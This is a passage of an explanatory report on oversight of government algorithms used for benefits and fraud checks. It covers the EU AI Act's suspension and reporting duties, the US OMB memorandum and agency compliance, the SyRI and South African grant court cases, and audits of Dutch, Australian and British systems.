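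The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a likely causal link between the AI system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The Act uses that last term only for conduct that affects people in several member states, so a scandal confined to one country would usually have the 15-day limit, even with tens of thousands of victims.

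The regulator has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. In the slowest lawful case, 22 days would pass between discovery and the regulator's response. At Robodebt's pace of 20,000 notices a week, about 63,000 more people would get a notice in that time, unless the agency had already suspended the system.

A regulator can step in without an incident report. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*, the regulator evaluates a system that seems to present a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the regulator requires corrective action, which can include withdrawal. If the operator doesn't do enough, the regulator can provisionally restrict or prohibit the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, the regulator must also require action when a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

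| Provision | Who must act | Trigger | Can it apply before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(5), monitoring | Deployer | Using the system | Yes |
| Article 26(5), suspension | Deployer | Reason to think the system may present a risk | Yes |
| Article 72 | Provider | Supplying the system | Yes |
| Article 73 | Provider | A serious incident | No |
| Article 79 | Regulator | Sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk | Yes |

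The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* lists remote monitoring and access to providers' data sets and source code among regulators' powers. A regulator with such access doesn't have to rely on written assurances like the false one the Dutch tax administration gave in 2017. Fines may be a weaker threat, because each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies.

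If one company supplies both the system and the language model it runs on, the EU's AI Office usually supervises that company and receives its incident reports. The national regulator still supervises the agency, so a fault in the system may involve both.

### When the EU duties begin

The European Union has postponed Article 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software that decides who is eligible for essential benefits. For high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices, the article applies from 2 August 2028.

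Articles 72, 73 and 79 belong to a different chapter and kept the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so Articles 72 and 73 probably have little effect yet. Article 79 isn't limited to high-risk systems, so a regulator can already use it, although it has few requirements to enforce.

In general, the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. But public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI in certain large EU databases.

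| Stand-alone high-risk system in a benefits agency | When Article 26(5) applies |
|---|---|
| New type of system, first used in January 2028 | From first use |
| In use since 2025, design unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |
| In use since 2025, significantly redesigned in 2028 | From the redesign |
| Bought in 2029, same unchanged model that another city first used in 2027 | By 2 August 2030 |

The last row follows from the European Union's explanation that the grace period depends on when the first unit of a model came into use. The amending regulation does not specify whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change in design. If retraining counts, an agency that retrains a faulty model would have to comply sooner than one that leaves the fault in place.

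### Was the delay justified?

The European Union delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators in time. Applying the rules anyway would have made compliance much more expensive. Finland told the Council of the EU that the public sector, like companies, needed to know well before August 2026 when the requirements would start. The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

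AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that consumer groups criticised the changes for weakening key protections, while industry associations wanted the EU to simplify the rules further.

The lack of agreed standards is a convincing reason to delay the technical requirements on providers, because a company can't easily prove its system is accurate enough if nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy. It is a much less convincing reason to delay the duty to suspend, since an agency doesn't need a European standard to stop using a system it already suspects is dangerous. The agency does need a regulator to notify, and some countries didn't have one, but the EU could have brought in the duty to suspend first and let agencies notify the regulator later. Until 2027 or 2030, people have to rely on data protection and equality law, which already applied during the Dutch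 scandals.

### The American memorandum

Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is binding on American federal agencies. It creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't rely on it alone to sue an agency that ignores it.

The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or access to government services. OMB presumes that a system is high-impact if it helps decide who gets important benefits, detect fraud or impose penalties, but an official can rebut this presumption in writing.

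Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before using it.
2. Write an impact assessment and have someone at the agency who didn't develop the system review it.
3. Monitor its performance and any harmful effects.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.
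7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Monitoring means testing and periodic human review "where feasible". Agencies must design it to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes, including drift, in the system, its data or how they use it. OMB doesn't set a frequency or an error threshold, or explicitly require agencies to compare how often the system flags different groups.

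Agencies have to stop using a high-impact system if they haven't put the minimum practices in place. They also need a plan for taking it out of use if it performs poorly, and must stop using it if they can't reduce its risks properly. The first rule is easy to check and can stop a system before it causes harm, but an agency can satisfy it by doing the paperwork well even if the model is bad. The other two depend on the agency's own judgement. Unlike an EU deployer, an agency doesn't have to report the risk to an outside regulator.

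An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer has to give written reasons, tell OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that the waiver is still justified. The agency must normally publish a summary.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. Agencies should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible, though it rarely is for a fraud check.

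### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to put the minimum practices in place. FedScoop contacted 28 of them and reported what followed in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Result | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported full compliance | Labor had one high-impact use left and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others from use. |
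| Left gaps | NASA was still developing monitoring for its only high-impact use. State gave no information on appeals for two uses and retired a third. |
| Reclassified systems | Energy decided that two versions of Microsoft's Copilot were not high-impact after all. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system, and its one deployed high-impact use still fell short. |
| Reported no high-impact uses | The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration |
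| Published no update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security |

Reclassifying a system has the same effect on compliance figures as fixing it. Reclassification can be legitimate, since a general office assistant may well have little influence on anyone's rights, and leaving it out of the high-impact category frees staff to examine more serious uses. Waivers were rare, and the one FedScoop describes was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that wasn't even classed as high-impact.

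The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) matters most here because it has more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages, many of them in immigration. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that immigration officers were already using Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, although the app's impact assessment was unfinished.

DHS published the update to its AI inventory in July, over three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards. DHS had also moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, although the tool had been operating since September 2025, and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. It removed the high-impact label and the completed safeguard entries for a traveller identification tool without giving a reason.

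DHS also retired Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to disappear while their cases were pending. It isn't clear whether the deadline influenced that decision. None of these updates shows an agency measuring a harmful effect and stopping a system because of it, so the agencies' responses to the deadline are better evidence of how they handle paperwork than of how they monitor their systems.

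EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the government's audit office found the required information in the January version of the inventory. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS has failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. An inventory can have every required entry and still reveal very little about how well a system works.

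A DHS directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's rules should still apply. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the directive requires no independent review, public notice or end date for waivers (FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026)).

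### When human review removes the duty to monitor

Agencies can avoid the minimum practices if an AI's output isn't a "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision and the AI is generally not a principal basis for it.

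This has some logic, because a mistake by the software matters less if an official really examines the application afresh. OPM also found that some agencies treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, which could discourage them from using harmless tools. It pointed out that classifying a system as high-impact doesn't prohibit its use.

But the argument assumes that human review works, and experiments show that people often follow biased advice. An agency can plant test cases to find out whether its reviewers catch errors, which is a form of monitoring. Under OPM's reading, the agency can skip this monitoring by assuming that the review works. OMB's own text is more cautious, since a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

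Independent review also takes staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture doubts the department can continue this review after losing resources.

Much depends on whether a use is labeled high-impact, and officials can disagree about the label. The Small Business Administration was piloting software to flag possible fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers told the agency's inspector general that this was not a high-impact use, but the inspector general disagreed. The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory, so an outsider who read only the inventory could not have questioned the label. The agency has agreed to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

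OMB's presumption supports the inspector general because it expressly includes detecting fraud in government services. The managers could reply that a flag only starts an investigation. Many Dutch agencies made a similar argument about their risk selection tools.

### Britain and the American states

Britain has no counterpart to Article 26(5). A public body there has to rely on more general laws, which require it to examine a risk but don't automatically require it to stop:

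- Under the UK GDPR, it must assess the effects of high-risk data processing beforehand and review the assessment when the risk changes. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the Information Commissioner before it starts.
- Under the Equality Act 2010, it must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. This duty continues after launch, so results like DWP's hit rates for older claimants should prompt it to reconsider the system.

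These laws apply to any kind of software. The Information Commissioner can order an organisation to stop processing data unlawfully. But a benefits agency that finds a fault can legally keep the system running if it has considered the risk and isn't otherwise breaking the law.

The American memorandum doesn't bind state governments, which run programmes such as unemployment insurance, so it wouldn't have covered Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud. Some states have their own rules. Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 (2023) has required the state's Department of Administrative Services to assess state agencies' AI systems continually since February 2024, to ensure that none causes unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. Because a central department does this work, agencies don't have to judge their own systems. The law doesn't specify how often the department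 must test each system or how large a disparity must be to count.

### Would these rules have covered Robodebt or the student grant checks?

OMB's minimum practices do not apply to systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Robodebt divided a person's income by the number of fortnights, and DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, added up points and multiplied them by a factor. People wrote the rules for both, so American agencies could have used either method without following the minimum practices.

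OMB also states that no system is too simple to count as AI. If DUO had used a statistical program to derive the same points from past investigations, its system would have been covered, even though the students' scores would have been the same.

The AI Act defines AI partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate an output, so software that only executes human-written rules, such as Robodebt's or DUO's, probably falls outside the Act too. Software that reasons with encoded knowledge is a less clear case, because the European Union's 2026 amendments list expert systems among the types of AI that conformity assessment bodies may examine. The Act might therefore cover Avola, the Dutch rule engine for welfare law.

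| System | American definition of AI | EU definition of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | No | Probably not |
| DUO's risk score | No | Probably not |
| Avola's encoded welfare law | Probably not | Unclear |
| Dutch childcare benefits model | Yes | Yes |
| British asylum summaries | Yes | Yes |

One reason to treat fixed rules differently is that anyone with access to them can read them and test them on a few cases, whereas a model with hundreds of inputs may behave in ways even its developers don't expect. Another is that a law covering all software might require an agency to assess every spreadsheet that adds up a claimant's income. But Robodebt's formula was easy to understand, and the Australian government still used it for years. Canada's directive covers fixed rules too, and limits the burden on agencies by adjusting most of its requirements to a system's likely effects.

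Even if the law had covered both systems, the two scandals would have needed different duties. In Robodebt, government lawyers had doubted that averaging was lawful before the first letter went out. A duty to suspend could have applied at once, although officials who misled the Ombudsman might also have failed to notify a regulator. At DUO, the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years. A duty to suspend would have had no effect until somebody compared the scores of students from different backgrounds, and Article 26(5) doesn't explicitly require that comparison.

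## Can courts and audit offices step in before anyone has been injured?

An agency's duty to suspend a risky system achieves little if its managers don't see the risk or prefer to ignore it. Somebody outside the agency then has to act. A court can stop a system, but only after somebody sues, and judges usually want to know how the system has affected that person. A national audit office, which checks how the government spends money and runs its programmes, can examine a system without waiting for a complaint.

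| Body | What starts its work | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A claim from somebody entitled to sue | A binding order, which an appeal may suspend |
| National audit office | Its own choice, or a request from parliament | Usually nothing beyond published findings and recommendations |
| Data protection authority in the EU | A complaint, a tip or its own choice | Fines, or a ban on processing the data |

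The need to show a personal injury can block an early challenge. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the claimants could not show that the government would intercept their own communications. Someone who suspects that a secret fraud model has scored them has the same problem. Dutch law offers a way to avoid this requirement, which a group of organisations used to challenge SyRI.

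### How SyRI worked

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked government records to find people and companies that might be defrauding the benefits or tax system or breaking labour law. The judgment of The Hague District Court (2020) describes how a project ran:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the minister of social affairs to start a project.
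2. They sent their records to a foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau, which replaced names and addresses with codes and linked the records.
3. Software awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones. A total above a preset cut-off was a potential hit.
4. The foundation restored the names behind these hits and sent their data to the ministry, where analysts decided who was worth investigating.
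5. The minister sent a risk report on each of these people to the participating bodies, which could use it for two years.

A risk report was therefore a flag. The ministry did not tell people that it had written one about them, though they could ask.

The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, education and benefits, and the judges found it hard to think of any personal data that it excluded. The government gave a few examples of indicators, such as renting several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles within a short time. It kept the real risk model secret, even from parliament, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*. Parliament had passed the law without debate, although the data protection authority and the Council of State had criticised the plan.

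### Winning without a victim

The claimants included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights and privacy groups, an organisation of psychotherapy practices, a council representing benefit recipients, and two well-known writers. They sued in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them.

The court rejected the writers' claims because they could not point to a concrete link between their own lives and the data in SyRI. The possibility that anybody's data might end up there was not enough. The council dropped out because it had no legal personality. But Dutch civil law lets an organisation sue to protect the interests it exists to promote, so the other four organisations could continue without finding anyone SyRI had wrongly flagged.

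The court examined the legislation itself, not a decision about a particular person. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. The State agreed that SyRI interfered with this right, so it had to show that the interference was necessary and proportionate. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government should use new technology to do so.

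The State lost because nobody could check the system. It did not explain how officials had validated the indicators, either in the legislation or in court. Officials had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, which created a real risk of bias against poor people and immigrants. The judges could not tell whether anything in the design reduced that risk. Each participating body decided for itself whether a project needed its data, but no independent body reviewed the full combination of data beforehand. On 5 February 2020 the court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect.

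Missing information therefore counted against the State. It would normally have weakened a claim for damages over a wrong flag, because the claimant has to prove what happened.

Whether the court acted before harm depends on what counts as harm. Nobody had proved that SyRI had cost anyone money. But the judgment came six years after the law took effect. By then the government had run five projects under it, and linking people's records had already interfered with their privacy.

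### What the judgment left open

The court did not prohibit risk profiles, find that SyRI had actually discriminated against anyone, or decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR. It allowed for secret indicators if other legal safeguards made up for the secrecy. The claimants won, but the court dismissed their remaining claims, including a request for the risk models used in two projects, so they did not learn how SyRI scored people.

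The government did not appeal the ruling, and it stopped using SyRI. Giving it up was probably easy, because the system seems never to have found much fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the ruling has little direct effect on other systems, since a more transparent one might survive a similar challenge. In 2024 parliament passed a law on data sharing by partnerships of public bodies. One legal scholar had described it as SyRI's successor when it was still a bill. The same year the data protection authority warned that agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms that discriminate, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

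The case also depended on the claimants knowing that SyRI existed. A law regulated it, and the minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette. DUO kept using its risk score for student grants for three years after SyRI ended, without a comparable public announcement that might have prompted someone to sue.

### South Africa's online grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 with little or no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, and about 8 million people now receive it. The court case over the grant concerns people the system had already excluded.

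The judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes how grant applicants were vetted. People could apply only online. Software then searched for their names in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and a bank check added up the money that had entered their account that month. Anyone who had received more than R624 was refused the grant. If the bank check and the databases disagreed, the bank check prevailed.

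Suppose an unemployed woman receives R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check registers the deposit, so she loses the grant for that month, although she can't spend the money on herself. Like Robodebt's averaging, this is a simple rule that anyone could have tested on a few realistic cases.

The judgment includes figures that allow a rough check on what happened after stricter rules took effect in April 2022.

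| Month | Applications | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall in successful applications to the new digital process. This is only partly convincing, because the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 that April. Approvals fell because far fewer people applied, perhaps because some needed time to apply under the new rules. The share of applications approved did not change, so an agency that monitored only its approval rate would have missed the fall.

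A year later most applicants had returned, and the agency rejected a larger share of them even though the income limit had risen to R624. The table can't show how many of them were eligible. A 2021 report by a South African research unit suggested that the existing checks wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The unit based this estimate on how old the unemployment data were and how often people changed jobs. The agency could have measured the error directly by investigating a random sample of refused applicants.

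### Why the High Court rejected the vetting

Two organisations sued in July 2023, partly in the public interest. Judge Leonard Twala ruled in their favour in January 2025, relying mainly on the constitutional right to social assistance.

Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government argued that applicants should keep their records up to date, which the judge called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He also accepted sworn statements from people the databases had wrongly excluded, since the government had not contradicted them. The bank check could not tell a wage from a gift or from money held for a relative, and the grant agency had itself called the check a blunt instrument in its reports. The judge concluded that the government kept using both checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

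The judge declared both checks invalid, ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices, and defined income as regular money from work, business or investments. He also removed a rule that barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal. He agreed that a grant needs safeguards against fraud, and let the application form keep asking people how much money they had received.

The claimants had suggested a milder remedy than striking down the bank check. The agency would have had six months to report how it would correct the faults, and would have ignored the check's results until the court was satisfied. This might have preserved a useful tool. By striking down the check, the judge avoided having to supervise software, but he also gave the agency less reason to repair it.

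### The government's appeal

The judge allowed the government to appeal because the case was complex and serious, allAfrica reported. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the treasury estimated that the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, and the grant agency's lawyer warned of "administrative paralysis" if people had to do the software's work. The claimants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied that offices would only have to help the minority who can't apply online. He argued that if the government wants fewer recipients, it should change the eligibility rules openly.

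This answer is strong on the online-only rule but weaker on the vetting, because the agency would still need a way to check the incomes of millions of people every month.

Brickhill also told the judges that people file about a million internal appeals a month and lose 99% of them, which he called a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The high refusal rate is poor evidence that nearly all the original decisions were right, because the appeals relied on the same faulty checks. If a tenth of the appellants were eligible, a sound procedure would grant 100,000 appeals a month instead of about 10,000.

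*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026 and that a planned basic income policy was waiting for its decision. An appeal normally suspends a court order in South Africa, and the agency was still checking bank accounts every month. Someone wrongly excluded for the 22 months after the High Court's judgment would have lost R8,140.

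| | SyRI | South African grant |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence of wrong decisions | None needed | Sworn statements and estimates |
| Main reason for the ruling | Nobody could verify the system | The checks excluded eligible people |
| Time from claim to first judgment | 22 months | 18 months |
| Did the system stop? | Yes | No, pending the appeal |

Waiting for proof of exclusion did not make the South African case easier to resolve, because by then millions of payments and a large part of the budget depended on the outcome.

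### Nine Dutch algorithms

Auditors can start earlier than courts because they don't need a claimant. The criteria in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) cover five areas: management and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, software security and maintenance, and ethics. The auditors had found that agencies built algorithms around the government's interests and paid too little attention to those of citizens.

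The Netherlands Court of Audit used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms from nine organisations for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Some were simple aids, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address. Others made part of a decision, for example on housing benefit.

Three of the nine met all the basic requirements and six did not, as the title of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) states. The most serious failures were at three organisations:

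- The police predicted where and when crime was likely but did not check the algorithm for bias.
- The office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself whether its software judged passport photos correctly.
- The migration directorate had outsourced its algorithm without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what.

None of these findings required proof that anyone had been harmed. The police would have failed the audit even if they had treated every neighbourhood fairly, because they had not checked whether they did. Such audits are therefore useful early, but passing one doesn't show that a system is harmless, because an agency can have clear responsibilities and secure software and still use a rule that ruins families.

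The result also can't show how common such failures are, because the auditors did not choose the nine algorithms at random. Even with a random sample of nine, the true share of failing algorithms could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

In a broader survey in October 2024, the auditors counted 433 AI systems that the central government was using or had tested, and found that about half had no proper risk assessment (DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024)). This suggests that many organisations had not applied the lessons of 2022, though the survey relied largely on their own reports.

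### Audits in Australia and Britain

In its 2025 report *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office*, the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements only partly effective. The tax office required an ethics assessment for its data projects but had not completed one for about three quarters of the AI models it was using. The auditors made seven recommendations, and the tax office agreed to them all. As with the Dutch police, the auditors found a missing check without having to show that a taxpayer had been wronged.

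Britain's National Audit Office reported on HMRC's use of travel data in 2026, after the child benefit checks had wrongly cut off thousands of families. The report can still help the next scheme, because it compares the pilot with the rollout and identifies the safeguard that managers had moved. An auditor could have found the same thing in July 2025, a month before the first letters, by asking how the rollout would differ from the pilot. An audit office can't follow every project that closely, so it needs to know which ones matter.

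### Finding out that a system exists

A public register of algorithms should tell outsiders what an agency uses, for what purpose and since when. The Dutch government has such a register, but only about 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in it. Some of the missing systems were experiments, which perhaps didn't need an entry. But 120 systems were in regular use, and even if all the registered systems were among them, more than four in five of those 120 were missing.

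Britain has required central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions published its record for the Universal Credit advances model in December 2025, about four years after it began using the model. Records published this late are of little help to anyone who wants to challenge a system before it affects people.

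Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies will have to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database once the high-risk rules apply. The database's section on policing, migration and border control will not be public. Software that follows fixed rules, including scores like DUO's, will probably not be in the database.

### Getting access to the supplier's system

Auditors need to be able to test a system as well as know about it. If an agency can't see how a supplier's software works, as with the Dutch passport photos and the job-matching platform in Barcelona, auditors can't find out from the agency's documents alone.

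In the contract, the agency can require the supplier not only to announce changes to the model but also to:

- let the agency and independent auditors run their own test cases;
- hand over the results of its accuracy and fairness tests;
- store logs long enough for a complaint or an appeal to use them.

Amsterdam published standard purchasing terms in 2020 that provide for audits of a supplier's algorithm without requiring the supplier to publish its source code. A small municipality may struggle to get a large software company to accept such terms. Municipalities that buy together have a better chance, and a national government can make the terms compulsory for every supplier.

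Article 77 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, request any documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system. They must need the documents for their work, but they don't have to wait for a victim to complain. If the documents don't show whether somebody's rights have been breached, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

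This could be a powerful tool, but most of the documents will not exist until the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 or later. The article also gives journalists and researchers no access. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that rights bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority rather than directly to the company or agency. This would spare companies duplicate requests, but rights bodies would then depend on how quickly another regulator works.

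### Would openness help fraudsters?

The Dutch government refused to reveal SyRI's risk models because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. This risk varies by indicator. In a project that preceded SyRI, officials in 65 municipalities compared people's water use with their declared living situation. A claimant who knows this can run a tap in an empty flat to make it look occupied. But claimants can't change their date of birth, and few would move to another neighbourhood to lower their score. An agency can therefore disclose that it uses age or neighbourhood and keep the exact threshold for water use confidential.

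Privacy is a harder objection, because rules that protect people can also prevent an audit. SyRI's operators had to destroy the data of anyone they cleared within four weeks of completing the analysis. This protected innocent people from a permanent file, but it also meant that a later auditor could not compare them with the people flagged or work out selection rates by group. An agency could solve much of this by having a statistics office calculate totals for each group before the data are destroyed.

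Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy towards auditors than towards anyone else. Suppliers have good reason to hide their code from competitors, but auditors don't compete with them and can sign confidentiality agreements. The journalists who tested Rotterdam's welfare model showed that outsiders can learn a lot from a model file and anonymised records.

Controlled access answers most of these objections by giving different people different information.

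| Information | Public | Person concerned | Auditor or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, types of data, test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for a flag | No | Yes, after any covert investigation | Yes |
| Exact weights and thresholds | If hard to exploit | If needed to contest a decision | Yes |
| Other people's records | No | No | Under supervision, or as totals |

Critics can reply that controlled access requires the public to trust a small group of experts, who may overlook what a benefit recipient would notice at once. DUO's rules support this objection, since anyone who knew Dutch schools could have guessed whom a higher factor for vocational students would affect. Confidential access should therefore supplement publication, and agencies should have to justify each item they withhold. Timing also matters, because the judges in The Hague did not consider later general supervision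 by the data protection authority a sufficient safeguard for SyRI.

### What happens after a critical finding?

A court order binds the government, but an appeal can postpone its effect for a long time, as in the South African case. Claimants can ask for an interim order that stops a system until the judgment, but they usually have to show that waiting would do serious harm, which is difficult when the system is secret.

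An audit office depends on ministers to carry out its recommendations, and they may accept one and then do little about it. The US audit office, GAO, has usually found that agencies carry out between 70% and 80% of its recommendations within four years. That figure covers all subjects, so the rate for AI may be different. Four years can also be too long to wait, because a faulty benefits system can affect hundreds of thousands of people in that time.

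If auditors could suspend systems themselves, they would become partly responsible for the results and couldn't easily audit their own decisions later. Suspension can also do damage. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm for assessing applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Ministers, unlike auditors, answer to parliament for such consequences.

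A deadline would leave the decision with the minister but make it harder to do nothing. After a serious finding, the minister could have 30 days to suspend the system or publish the reasons for keeping it. The auditors could meanwhile send any evidence of unlawful data processing to the data protection authority, which can prohibit the processing. Under such a rule, the Dutch police would have had a month to check their crime predictions for bias, stop using them, or explain in public why they were doing neither.
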